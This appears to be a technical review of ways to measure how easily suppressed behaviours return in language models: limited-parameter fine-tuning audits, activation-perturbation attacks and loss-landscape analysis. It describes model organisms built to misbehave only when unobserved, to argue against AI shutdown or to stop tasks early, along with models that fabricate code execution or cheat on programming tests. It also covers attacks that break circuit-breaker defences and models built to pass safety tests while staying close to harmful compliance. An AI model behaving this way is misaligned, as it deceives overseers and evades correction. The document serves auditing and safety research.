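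The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much information they store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) had models memorize data and found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter. Eliciting uses far less of this capacity. According to Donoway and colleagues, methods that train few parameters start to fall behind full fine-tuning when EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for eliciting, and about 1 bit for teaching. The lower threshold for eliciting doesn't mean that it needs more parameters than teaching, because it involves far fewer bits in total.

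Examples, parameters and prompts all become comparable if the tester measures the length of a complete recipe for adapting the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, at performance δ and given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where P is a program that has access to the model. The program's length includes any training data, new parameters or prompt it contains, but not standard software. This is a restoration cost with program length as its unit and no separate floor on usefulness. No procedure can compute the true minimum, so every program that works gives only an upper bound.

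The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Models with only pretraining usually needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while post-trained models needed several orders of magnitude less. If those long programs are close to the shortest possible, a capability can be present after pretraining and still take a lot of information to bring out, so a large requirement would not prove that the capability was missing.

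### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied this approach to tendencies in November 2026. Their method is for an auditor who suspects that a model misbehaves in some situations but doesn't know which. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, but lets training change only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Training usually lasts 100 steps, and a second model regularly scores the answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behavior. The result is a ratio called Recovered Elicitability:

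R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is the score after training a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the score after training all of them for the same number of steps. If a model already has the behavior, R should be higher at small p than for a comparison model or behavior.

The method works only when training can change an intermediate fraction of the parameters. When training can change very few, no model learns the behavior and every score stays near zero. When it can change all of them, even a model without the tendency learns the behavior within 100 steps, and R equals 1 by definition. In between, training is strong enough to spread a behavior that the model already shows in some situations, but too weak to teach it to a model that lacks it.

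Storage space probably doesn't limit learning at these fractions. A LoRA adapter for a large model can have tens of millions of parameters, so 5% of them could still store far more information than a few hundred examples provide. Changing fewer parameters also makes each training step alter the model's behavior less, so the method may mostly measure how quickly a behavior spreads.

#### Five pairs of models

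Kane and colleagues first tested the method on models they had built from Qwen3-8B. Five were model organisms that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. One agreed with flawed arguments, one left out obvious dangers, one stopped partway through lists of tasks, one argued against shutting down AI systems, and one recommended quick fixes with bad long-term effects. Each had a control model that was trained with the same instructions but learned to behave well in every case.

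Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the model organisms from their controls. These attacks supplied an admission or description of the bad behavior and had the model continue it. The judge counted an attack as successful if the model acknowledged, described or explained the behavior. A control model can do that without having the tendency, and an organism may misbehave without being able to describe what it does. The result shows that confessions elicited this way didn't identify the organisms, but it leaves open whether prompting can bring out the behavior itself.

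The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 examples of the relevant behavior, none of which mentioned oversight. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every organism took up its behavior faster than its control did. For most behaviors the gap was widest when they trained 3–10% of the parameters, but for laziness (stopping partway through lists) it was widest at 10–50%.

An auditor may have no control model in practice, so Kane and colleagues also trained each organism on all five behaviors, using the four it didn't have as controls. At 5%, four of the organisms recovered nearly all of their own behavior and much less of the others. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect the format was responsible, because laziness involves lists and the other behaviors involve ordinary prose.

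#### Seven AuditBench models

Testing models built by others is harder, because the testers can't design the hidden behavior to suit their method. AuditBench is a collection of models that other researchers gave hidden behaviors and then trained not to confess to them. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models against criteria set in advance. They kept seven that showed the hidden behavior in more than half of their answers to triggering prompts, and much more often than Qwen3-14B, the original model for all of them.

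This time, the 200 training examples showed a related behavior instead of the hidden one. For a model that invents citations, the examples contained real references with a false author added. For a model that cheats on programming tests, they contained recommendations to use a forbidden answer key to solve puzzles. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when the researchers trained 10–20% of the LoRA parameters.

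So an auditor may not need to guess a hidden behavior exactly. But the screening removed models that flatter users, defer to their mistakes or subtly promote themselves, so the seven successes come from models whose behavior is obvious once triggered. The comparison was also less controlled than the one with the five pairs, because Qwen3-14B hadn't gone through the extra training that gave the AuditBench models their behaviors. That training might have made them easier to change in general. Fine-tuning each model on an unrelated behavior would have tested this.

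#### Two publicly available models

Nobody deliberately gave the last two models their hidden behaviors. Earlier research found that Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Another team used an automated search to find prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't. In about a million attempts, the same search found no prompts that make it lash out at users, and in about 920,000 it found none that make it recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues used those two behaviors as controls for Qwen. For Gemma, they used answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

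| Model and behavior | R at 5% | Smallest tested fraction at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fabricated code execution | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Qwen, lashing out | 0.00 | 10% |
| Qwen, recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15% |
| Gemma, distress | 0.89 | already present |
| Gemma, answering in Greek | 0.00 | 10% |
| Gemma, mentioning birds | 0.00 | 15% |

The Qwen result is the more convincing of the two, because the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviors before training, and the search had already established which of them it shows. The 95% confidence interval for fabricated execution, 0.50 to 0.78, is well above zero.

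Gemma's ratio of 0.89 overstates the effect of training, because the formula doesn't subtract the starting score. Gemma scored 15 for distress before any fine-tuning, 35 after training 5% of the parameters and 39 after training all of them. With no training, the ratio would be 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 0.83, which is still high. The denominator also depends on when the score is measured, since it peaked at 61 after 20 steps of full fine-tuning before falling to 39. Dividing by 61 instead would lower the original ratio to 0.57.

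Kane and colleagues also compared Gemma with two models that don't express distress, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Here, Gemma needed 15–25% of the parameters to match the distress it showed after full fine-tuning, while the other two couldn't match their own fully fine-tuned scores with up to 25%. The fraction needed therefore varied between comparisons, even for the same model and behavior.

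### Does "easily brought out" mean "already there"?

If a model picks up a behavior readily when fine-tuning changes only a few parameters, it may have a hidden tendency toward that behavior, or the behavior may be easy for any model to learn. Claiming to have run code takes only a small change to an ordinary helpful answer, whereas lashing out at users goes against a chat model's usual tone and its safety training. Qwen might learn fabricated execution faster for that reason alone. One set of examples may also have been easier to imitate, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote those of fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others.

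A control model tests this explanation, because an easy behavior should be easy for that model as well. Kane and colleagues reported no control model for the Qwen experiment. A control behavior addresses a different possibility, that the suspect model is easier to change in every respect. Ruling out both explanations takes four measurements, combined as

D = [R(M, B) − R(M, B′)] − [R(M₀, B) − R(M₀, B′)]

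where M is the suspect model, M₀ the control model, B the suspected behavior and B′ the control behavior. If B is simply easier than B′, the two brackets should be about equal and D close to zero. The experiment with five organisms and five behaviors comes closest to this design, since each organism serves as a control for the others. For Gemma, the researchers tested both control models and control behaviors, but didn't train the control models on Greek or bird references.

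Even a large D can't show whether a model already has a tendency that would appear in use or would just acquire one easily. The original GPT-OSS-20B, for example, rarely gave misaligned answers until it had a little training on flawed code. It may have learned everything it needed for such answers in pretraining without being inclined to give them. Other evidence can establish that a tendency exists, such as the prompts that make Qwen claim to have run code, but an auditor who had such prompts would have less need for the test.

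Limiting the number of trained parameters might even help create a broad tendency. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) compared LoRA adapters with ranks from 2 to 512, where a higher rank means more parameters. Misalignment after training on insecure code was highest at intermediate ranks of around 50. The researchers suggest that a limited adapter changes the model's general character because this is an easier way to produce insecure code than learning the narrow skill. If so, when a behavior spreads quickly under restricted training, the restriction may be part of the cause.

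A negative result is also hard to interpret. The laziness organism certainly had the unwanted behavior, but an auditor who trained 5% of its parameters and compared laziness with the other four behaviors would have missed it. Comparing the organism with its matched control revealed the difference when larger fractions were trained. Auditors seldom have such a control, a model that differs from the suspect one only in the training that created the behavior. OLMo and Gemma, by contrast, differ in their data, design and safety training, and any of these could affect how fast they learn to express distress.

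Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses hidden behaviors, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The most informative fraction ranged from 3% to 50% across their experiments, and an auditor who tries many fractions and reports the largest gap is more likely to find a large gap by chance. A realistic trial would set in advance the fraction and the gap size that counts as a detection. It would then give auditors models with and without hidden behaviors, and compare their verdicts with those of auditors who used the same computing time to search for prompts.

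## How large a change to internal activations is needed?

A tester can also change the model's activations while it reads a prompt, without changing its weights. If a tiny change turns a refusal into an answer, the model was close to answering, even if ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this.

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then updates the list at every token position, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per position. The tester picks a layer, adds a vector δ (a perturbation) to the numbers there, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The quantity to measure is

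r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : B(g(h(x) + δ)) ≥ b }

where h(x) stands for the activations at that layer on prompt x, g for the rest of the model, and ‖δ‖ for the size of the perturbation. B and b are the behavior score and threshold from the definition of restoration cost, so r(x) is a restoration cost for one prompt, in units of distance. The floor on usefulness applies here too.

### Norms and straight boundaries

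Testers mostly measure the size of a change with the L2 norm or the maximum norm. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. The vector (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5 and a maximum norm of 4. The two can differ much more when a vector has more entries. Changing each of Gemma's 2,304 numbers at one position by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of 0.48 (0.01 × √2,304).

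If a straight boundary separates the two behaviors, a formula gives the smallest change exactly. Suppose a model refuses when w·h is less than b and complies otherwise, where w is a fixed vector at right angles to the boundary and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The L2 distance to the boundary is then

r = (b − w·h) / ‖w‖

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin et al., 2026) uses this formula to calculate how far activations must move to fool a detector of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails.

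If there are two activations, with h = (1, 2), w = (3, 4) and b = 21, then w·h is 3 + 8 = 11 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance to the boundary is (21 − 11)/5 = 2. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (1.2, 1.6), which moves the point to (2.2, 3.6). Under the maximum norm, the smallest change increases both activations equally, and the distance is 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.43.

The size of the change needed depends on its direction. In this example, a change in the direction (4, −3) is parallel to the boundary, so it never crosses it at any size. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost parallel to a given boundary. Typically only about 1/48 of a random change's length points toward the boundary, so the change has to be about 48 times as long as the shortest one that crosses it.

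### Searching for the smallest change

The boundary between refusing and complying in a real model is curved and has no known formula, so testers search for a perturbation δ that makes the model comply. They choose a target output, usually a short agreeable opening, and calculate how each number in δ affects the target's probability. They then adjust δ slightly to make the target more likely, shrink it back if it has passed the size limit, and repeat. They run this procedure, called projected gradient descent, at several size limits. The smallest limit at which it succeeds is an upper bound on r(x).

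A weak search makes that bound too high. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (*Soft Prompt Threats*, 2024) attacked the embeddings of four open chat models without limiting the size of the change. When they optimized separately for each harmful request, the models' replies opened agreeably after nine steps on average. They did not test whether the size of the change needed was related to a model's robustness.

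A later re-test shows how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's search method. Circuit breaking, the defense that stops harmful text from producing its usual activations, had seemed to resist embedding attacks of unlimited size. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the same two models with a different optimizer and a more meaningful starting text. They then sampled 20 responses per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful.

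| Search | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The size of the change was unlimited in every row. The first improvement required no extra computation, and the second came partly from having more chances to succeed. An activation test therefore needs to limit both the size of the change and the amount of search, including the number of steps, restarts and sampled responses.

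A tester who wants the smallest vector should run the search from several random starts, because it can settle on different solutions, and some may be much longer than others. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that vectors trained from different random starts to produce the same text often end up far apart.

Testers can choose the number of steps as they would for other attacks, by raising it until the attack stops improving. In *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), an attack on a robot controller stopped improving at about 200 steps.

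*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) fully states its budget for changing activations, though the budget was for training a defense rather than testing one. It allowed changes with an L2 norm below 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and ran the search for 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

### Choices that change the number

The size of the change needed depends on the layer where it is applied. A change near the input passes through almost the whole model, which can amplify it or cancel it out, while a change near the output has little computation left to influence. Activations also differ in size from layer to layer, so a change with the same L2 norm can be large relative to the activations at one layer and negligible at another.

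**Token positions.** A perturbation may apply to every token or only to some. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), for example, changes activations at the positions of the prompt but not of the answer. If each of n positions gets a change with an L2 norm of e, the norm of the whole perturbation is

√(e² + e² + … + e²) = √(n × e²) = e × √n

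If the change at every position has norm e = 0.5, the total norm is 2 for a 16-token prompt and 8 for a 256-token prompt. A fixed limit on the total norm therefore allows less change per token in longer prompts. Reporting the norm per position or the maximum norm avoids this dependence on length.

Dividing the norm of a change by the average activation norm at that layer makes its size easier to compare across layers and models. A change of norm 6 is 30% of an activation vector with norm 20, but only 3% of one with norm 200. If a tester limits changes to a fraction of the largest single activation value in the prompt, one unusually large value raises the limit for all the other activations.

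Some activations vary much more between prompts than others. A change of 1 is trivial for an activation with a standard deviation of 10 but extreme for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale, and full whitening also removes correlations between them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) compared plain and normalized distances and found no clear difference. However, it used them to limit perturbations when training defenses, and a measured distance could still depend heavily on the choice.

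A search that changes each token position separately can succeed with a smaller change than one that must add the same vector at every position of every prompt. On a 20-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the separate search can adjust 46,080 numbers, and it starts afresh on each prompt, while the shared vector has only 2,304. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effect of a shared vector, often called a steering vector, varies between samples and is unreliable for many behaviors, so an average can hide prompts on which the vector does nothing.

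### Models built to be close to harmful ones

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a model can pass ordinary tests while remaining close to harmful behavior. They deliberately built such models from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They tested compliance with harmful requests, not a broader misaligned tendency.

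They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful answers. At a middle layer and the last token of the prompt, they used the difference between the copy's and the original's average activations on harmful prompts as a "harmful direction". They then trained another copy of the original to normally refuse harmful requests but comply when they added a vector in this direction at every position of the middle layer. The vector's length was 6% of the average activation norm. The training also kept the model's ordinary predictions close to the original's and pulled its middle-layer activations toward those of the harmful model. They call the result a dissociated model.

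On 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated models complied at rates of 0%, 0% and 5%, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% for the originals. Jailbreak prompts didn't consistently distinguish them either, though there were only 15. A simple classifier that the researchers had trained on the original's activations to tell refusals from harmful answers worked equally well on both. The classifier averaged activations over the response, but the important difference was at the end of the prompt, where the dissociated models' middle-layer activations had moved 98–99% of the way toward the harmful model's along the harmful direction. By the final layer they had mostly moved back.

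#### The latent vulnerability score

The researchers measured how much harm a perturbation causes relative to its size. For a single prompt, their latent vulnerability score is

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / [ log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001 ]

where y is the normal output, y′ the output after the perturbation, and S a harmlessness score from a separate model. The logarithm keeps a few very large perturbations from dominating, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The score for a layer is the median over 24 prompts.

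A high score means that a small change made the output much more harmful, but the score doesn't measure the smallest change needed. Suppose a model's harmlessness falls by 2.2 points as soon as the perturbation reaches a norm of 2, and falls no further with larger perturbations. The score is then 0 at a norm of 1, 2.0 at a norm of 2, and 1.0 at a norm of 8. Because the norm covers all positions together, making the prompt 16 times longer could raise the norm from 2 to 8 and halve the score for the same drop in harmlessness. A model that already gives harmful answers also scores near zero, because its harmlessness can't fall much further.

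To calculate the score, the researchers ran a ten-step search with a separate change at each position, limiting every entry to 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the largest activation in the prompt. In another test, on 100 prompts, they ran a 16-step search at the middle layer with an L2 limit equal to the 6% used in training, but they did not give this search the harmful direction. They repeated both tests with random perturbations within the same limits. They also tried adding the harmful direction without a search.

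The table gives results at the middle layer, first for the original model and then for the dissociated model. The percentages are rates of harmful compliance, and the vulnerability scores use the 0.1% limit.

| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized change, 6% of norm | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Random change, 6% of norm | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Harmful direction, 6% of norm | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
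| Latent vulnerability score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |

The optimized changes separate the models clearly on Gemma and Llama. The contrast is weaker on Qwen because the original model already gave way on nearly half of the prompts. Qwen's original was the easiest of the original models to break, yet it has the lowest vulnerability score in the table. The researchers warn that the score depends on each model's activation scale, so they compare it only between versions of the same model. Even in those comparisons, the typical per-prompt difference was clearly above zero for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen.

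The effect also depended on the layer. Adding the harmful direction at 6% of the norm worked on Gemma only at layer 13, where the researchers had trained the weakness. On Llama it worked at layers 13–15, and on Qwen at layers 16–19. Random directions had no effect on the dissociated Gemma and Llama models, even at 24% of the norm. On Qwen, a random direction of that size produced 92% compliance, so a large enough change in almost any direction may make that model comply.

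The vulnerability score gave misleading results at both ends of the network. It reached 25.4 on Llama and 20.5 on Qwen at the embeddings, but stayed below 1 on Gemma. The researchers attribute this to the scale of the embeddings. When ‖δ‖ is small, log(1 + ‖δ‖) is close to ‖δ‖, so dividing by it can produce a very large score from slight damage. The score fell to zero in the last layers, even though a separate judge still rated 25% of Qwen's perturbed outputs as harmful.

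These results prove that a model can look safe in the researchers' ordinary tests and still comply with harmful requests after a small, known change to its activations, but not that normal training produces such models. The search wasn't given the harmful direction, but it used the layer and size of change at which the researchers had trained the model to comply. An auditor wouldn't know these and would have to try many layers and sizes.

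The researchers also tested four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, a 6% push along a direction related to refusal made the model comply with 16 of 60 requests, compared with 8 for a push in a random direction. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two pushes. One of these, a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breaking, never complied under any perturbation, although Schwinn and Geisler had broken the same defense on Llama-3-8B every time. Their attack changed embeddings instead of middle layers, had no size limit and used a stronger search, any of which could explain the different result.

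### Forcing an output

The main objection to activation tests is that a strong enough perturbation can make a model produce almost anything. If so, a harmful answer produced this way may be weak evidence of how the model would respond to text.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, gave early evidence of this. Fort searched for changes to the activations just after the embedding layer that would make a model continue a text with randomly chosen tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, changing the activations of one token was enough to dictate about 120 tokens exactly, in half of the attempts. The longest string that a perturbation could dictate followed the rule

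t = κ × f × a / n

where a is the number of tokens whose activations the search may change and f the fraction of numbers it may change at each. One perturbation has to work on n prompts at once, each with its own target, and κ is a constant for the model. Fort limited how many activations could change but not how far. Across models, κ grew roughly in line with the number of activations per position. This fits Fort's explanation that the control comes from having so many numbers to adjust.

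*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single trained input vector could make an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. Since the model had no hidden tendency to recite those random words, the vector must have supplied most of the information.

A proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) supports the objection in a different way. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Under the paper's assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely moves the activations to a point that no prompt can produce. But this only rules out an exact match. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily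 close to it. The paper leaves open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which matters more for judging whether a prompt could have a similar effect.

#### How well the replies work

One reply is that most tests of refusals specify only the first few words of the answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a four-token opening contains at most about 70 bits of information. If the model then writes a page of correct instructions, the search can't have supplied them, because its target included only the opening. This reply works well for testing whether a model still has dangerous knowledge, but it fails if the search optimizes for the answers themselves. Text attacks have the same problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that an optimized text prefix raised a base model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 39.9%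 to 53.8%. The paper interprets this as the prefix adding knowledge, though it may also have brought out some that the model already had.

It is harder for one perturbation to dictate a model's output on many prompts at once. By Fort's rule, a perturbation that can dictate 120 tokens on one prompt can dictate only about one token on each of 120 prompts with different targets, though this is an extrapolation because Fort tested at most eight prompts at once. Schwinn and colleagues trained a shared embedding attack on 130 harmful requests, and it succeeded on 93.6% of the other 390. The attack could not have contained a separate answer to each request. However, one or two tokens may be enough to force an agreeable opening, and a shared perturbation can force the same opening on every prompt. Its success is therefore good evidence that the content came from the model, but weaker evidence that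 the model was inclined to provide it.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten knowledge about Harry Potter. The unlearned model answered 3.6% of 55 questions correctly, and an attack that changed the embeddings in the same way for every question raised this to 30.9%. Separate attacks on each question did slightly worse, probably because they overfitted to the target opening. A shared attack trained on a quarter of the questions still got 28.6% of the others right, so it had not simply memorized answers. But a question counted as answered if any of several outputs was correct, and sampling the unperturbed model 100 times reached 27.8%. The knowledge was clearly still in the model, but changing the embeddings recovered little more of it than repeated sampling did.

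Random controls are of limited use against the objection that an optimized search could force compliance from any model. They show whether a model breaks under any disturbance of a given size, but a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely moves toward any particular boundary. An optimized vector will therefore usually beat it, even when the optimizer is forcing an unnatural output. Running the same search on a reference model is more informative. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, optimized changes of equal relative size broke the original Gemma on 3% of prompts and the dissociated one on 54%. If the search could force compliance from any model with changes of that size, the two rates would have been similar.

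Another control is to test the same perturbation on the model from before the suppression. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) did this with image generators trained to forget nudity or Van Gogh's style. Embeddings that brought the material back also worked on the original generator 84–98% of the time. The paper concludes that the embeddings use associations the original had already learned. However, the original and unlearned models have similar weights, so a vector that forces an output from one might also force it from the other.

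Size limits help only if they reflect the activations that ordinary text produces. Casper and colleagues kept each perturbed activation between its lowest and highest values in a batch of normal examples. This rules out extreme values but not unnatural combinations. For example, if two activations both range from −1 to 1 but are always equal, (1, −1) is within both ranges but never occurs. A relative limit of 6% has a similar weakness, because a small step in a direction in which activations never vary may be more unnatural than a large step in a direction in which they often vary. Testers could make such limits more meaningful by comparing them with the differences in activations between ordinary prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

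Perhaps the cleanest way around the objection is to search without specifying an output. The method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* searches for vectors at an early layer that change later activations as much as possible. Using only one prompt, it found vectors that overrode safety training and others that brought out hidden behaviors triggered by a backdoor. The search was given no description of these behaviors, so it could not have been optimizing for them. However, a search without a target may miss the behavior an auditor cares about, so failing to find that behavior is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

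The objection is hardest to answer for misaligned tendencies, because a change of tone or attitude requires much less information than a set of facts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, power seeking and hallucination were among the easiest behaviors to amplify with steering vectors. Strong steering made the text incoherent, and the direction of the vector mattered far more than its length. The paper takes this as a sign that models have distinct internal representations of these behaviors. But a model that can write a deceptive character needs such a representation even if it has no tendency to deceive. A test of suppression would have to compare how much steering is needed to produce the behavior before safety training, after it, and in a reference model that never had the tendency.

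Whether a prompt could have the same effect as the vector doesn't matter to someone who has the weights, because they can add the vector directly. When people can reach a model only through text, an activation test is useful if its results predict what prompts can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success rates of activation attacks and prompt attacks are correlated.

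## What does the shape of the loss landscape show?

Fine-tuning tests and activation tests both estimate how hard the unwanted behavior is to restore by trying to restore it, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. The loss landscape might let a tester predict this difficulty without a full attack. Fine-tuning starts at the released weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. The shape of the landscape around the starting point affects how long this takes, and a tester can measure some of that shape without a long training run, and sometimes without any harmful data.

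The surface formed by the model's safety score at each setting of the weights shows how far the weights can move before the unwanted behavior returns. A second surface, the harmful loss, measures the model's error at predicting harmful answers and affects how quickly training can move the weights that far. The studies below tested refusals, hazardous knowledge, general skills and image recognition, but none tested a misaligned tendency such as hint-following.

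### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of the first surface in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing until the changes reached a certain size, and then their refusals collapsed abruptly. They named the flat region before the collapse a "safety basin".

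To choose a direction, they drew a random number for every weight from a normal distribution and then rescaled the numbers layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and dᵢ for the random numbers drawn for that layer. The altered model has weights θ + αd̂, so setting α to 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their norm. Without the rescaling, a change that barely affects a layer with large weights could drastically alter one with small weights.

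Their score, VISAGE, is the average safety margin along such directions:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)] for α between −0.5 and 0.5

where ASR(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that the altered model doesn't refuse. They stopped at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it. They averaged the score over three random directions, after trying eight and finding that three gave nearly the same result. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3.

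The average combines the depth of the basin with its width. Suppose one model complies with 5% of requests over 80% of the range and 80% over the rest, while another complies with 20% everywhere. Both score 80, although only the first has an edge that fine-tuning could push it over. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the default system prompt lowered the score of an early Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8 without changing any weights.

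Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a way to predict the risk from fine-tuning, but they tested this on only two models. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to break both, with LLaMA2 complying with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher VISAGE score was slightly safer each time, but a meaningless score would rank two models correctly half the time.

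### Random directions and the worst ones

The later paper *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random directions with the most damaging ones. It tested refusals, mathematics, coding and general knowledge in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four abilities had basins in random directions. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions leave the score unchanged when the random change to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01.

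They then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, keeping the length of the change the same. Even the smallest step they plotted in this direction destroyed every ability they measured. A model's basin can therefore be wide in almost every direction but very narrow in a few.

Where fine-tuning falls between these extremes depends on the data. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, led in a direction where abilities declined sooner. Ten training steps on harmful requests gave a direction along which refusals declined very steeply while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact, which is the combination an attacker wants.

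A measure based on random directions will usually miss a particular direction that leads to harmful behavior, just as random changes to activations barely move them toward any particular boundary. The problem is worse for weights, which far outnumber activations. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change must typically be about 84,000 times (the square root of 7 billion) as long as a targeted one to move the weights equally far toward harmful behavior. Peng and colleagues met the same problem when plotting the path of fine-tuning. Random directions are nearly at right angles to that path, so the researchers used the line between the original and fine-tuned weights instead.

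Random directions may be more useful for predicting the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model while adding random noise to its weights, which widened its basin. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained in other ways. This experiment concerned general language ability, so it doesn't show that a wide basin preserves refusals.

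The flat floor of a basin also depends on how testers score the answers. The researchers found basins when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, but a smooth slope when they measured the probabilities the model assigned to answers. A harmful answer could therefore become steadily more likely while the refusal rate stayed the same. The researchers argue that right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't explain the basins, because the wording of answers inside a basin often changes while the answers remain correct. Different scoring might also explain why Peng and colleagues saw general knowledge decline gradually, with no basin.

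#### A guarantee that covers very little

Basins do provide something that attacks can't, a lower bound on the change needed to restore a behavior. Suppose a tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and the noisy model has an average safety score of p, between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance ‖Δθ‖, the average score of the noisy model is at least

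Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any data and any training method, because it depends only on how far the weights move.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038, measured across all 7 billion weights. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate on its first step. With a learning rate of 0.00001, that step moves the weights by a total of about 0.00001 × √(7 billion), or 0.84, which is over 200 times that distance. The guarantee applies only to the model with noise added, and an attacker who has the weights can leave the noise out.

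### Curvature and training speed

Measures of curvature concern the harmful loss, and a model with only two weights shows why curvature matters. Suppose its loss is

L(x, y) = ½ (k x² + y²)

so that the best values of x and y are both zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has k and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The surface is therefore k times as curved along x as along y. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size η from each weight:

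x becomes (1 − ηk) x, and y becomes (1 − η) y.

If η is more than 2/k, x overshoots zero by more than its previous distance and grows with every step. The steep direction therefore limits the step size for both weights. With η = 1/k, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks only by a factor of 1 − 1/k each time. To reduce y 100-fold, the number of steps t must satisfy

(1 − 1/k)ᵗ = 1/100, so t = ln 100 / −ln(1 − 1/k)

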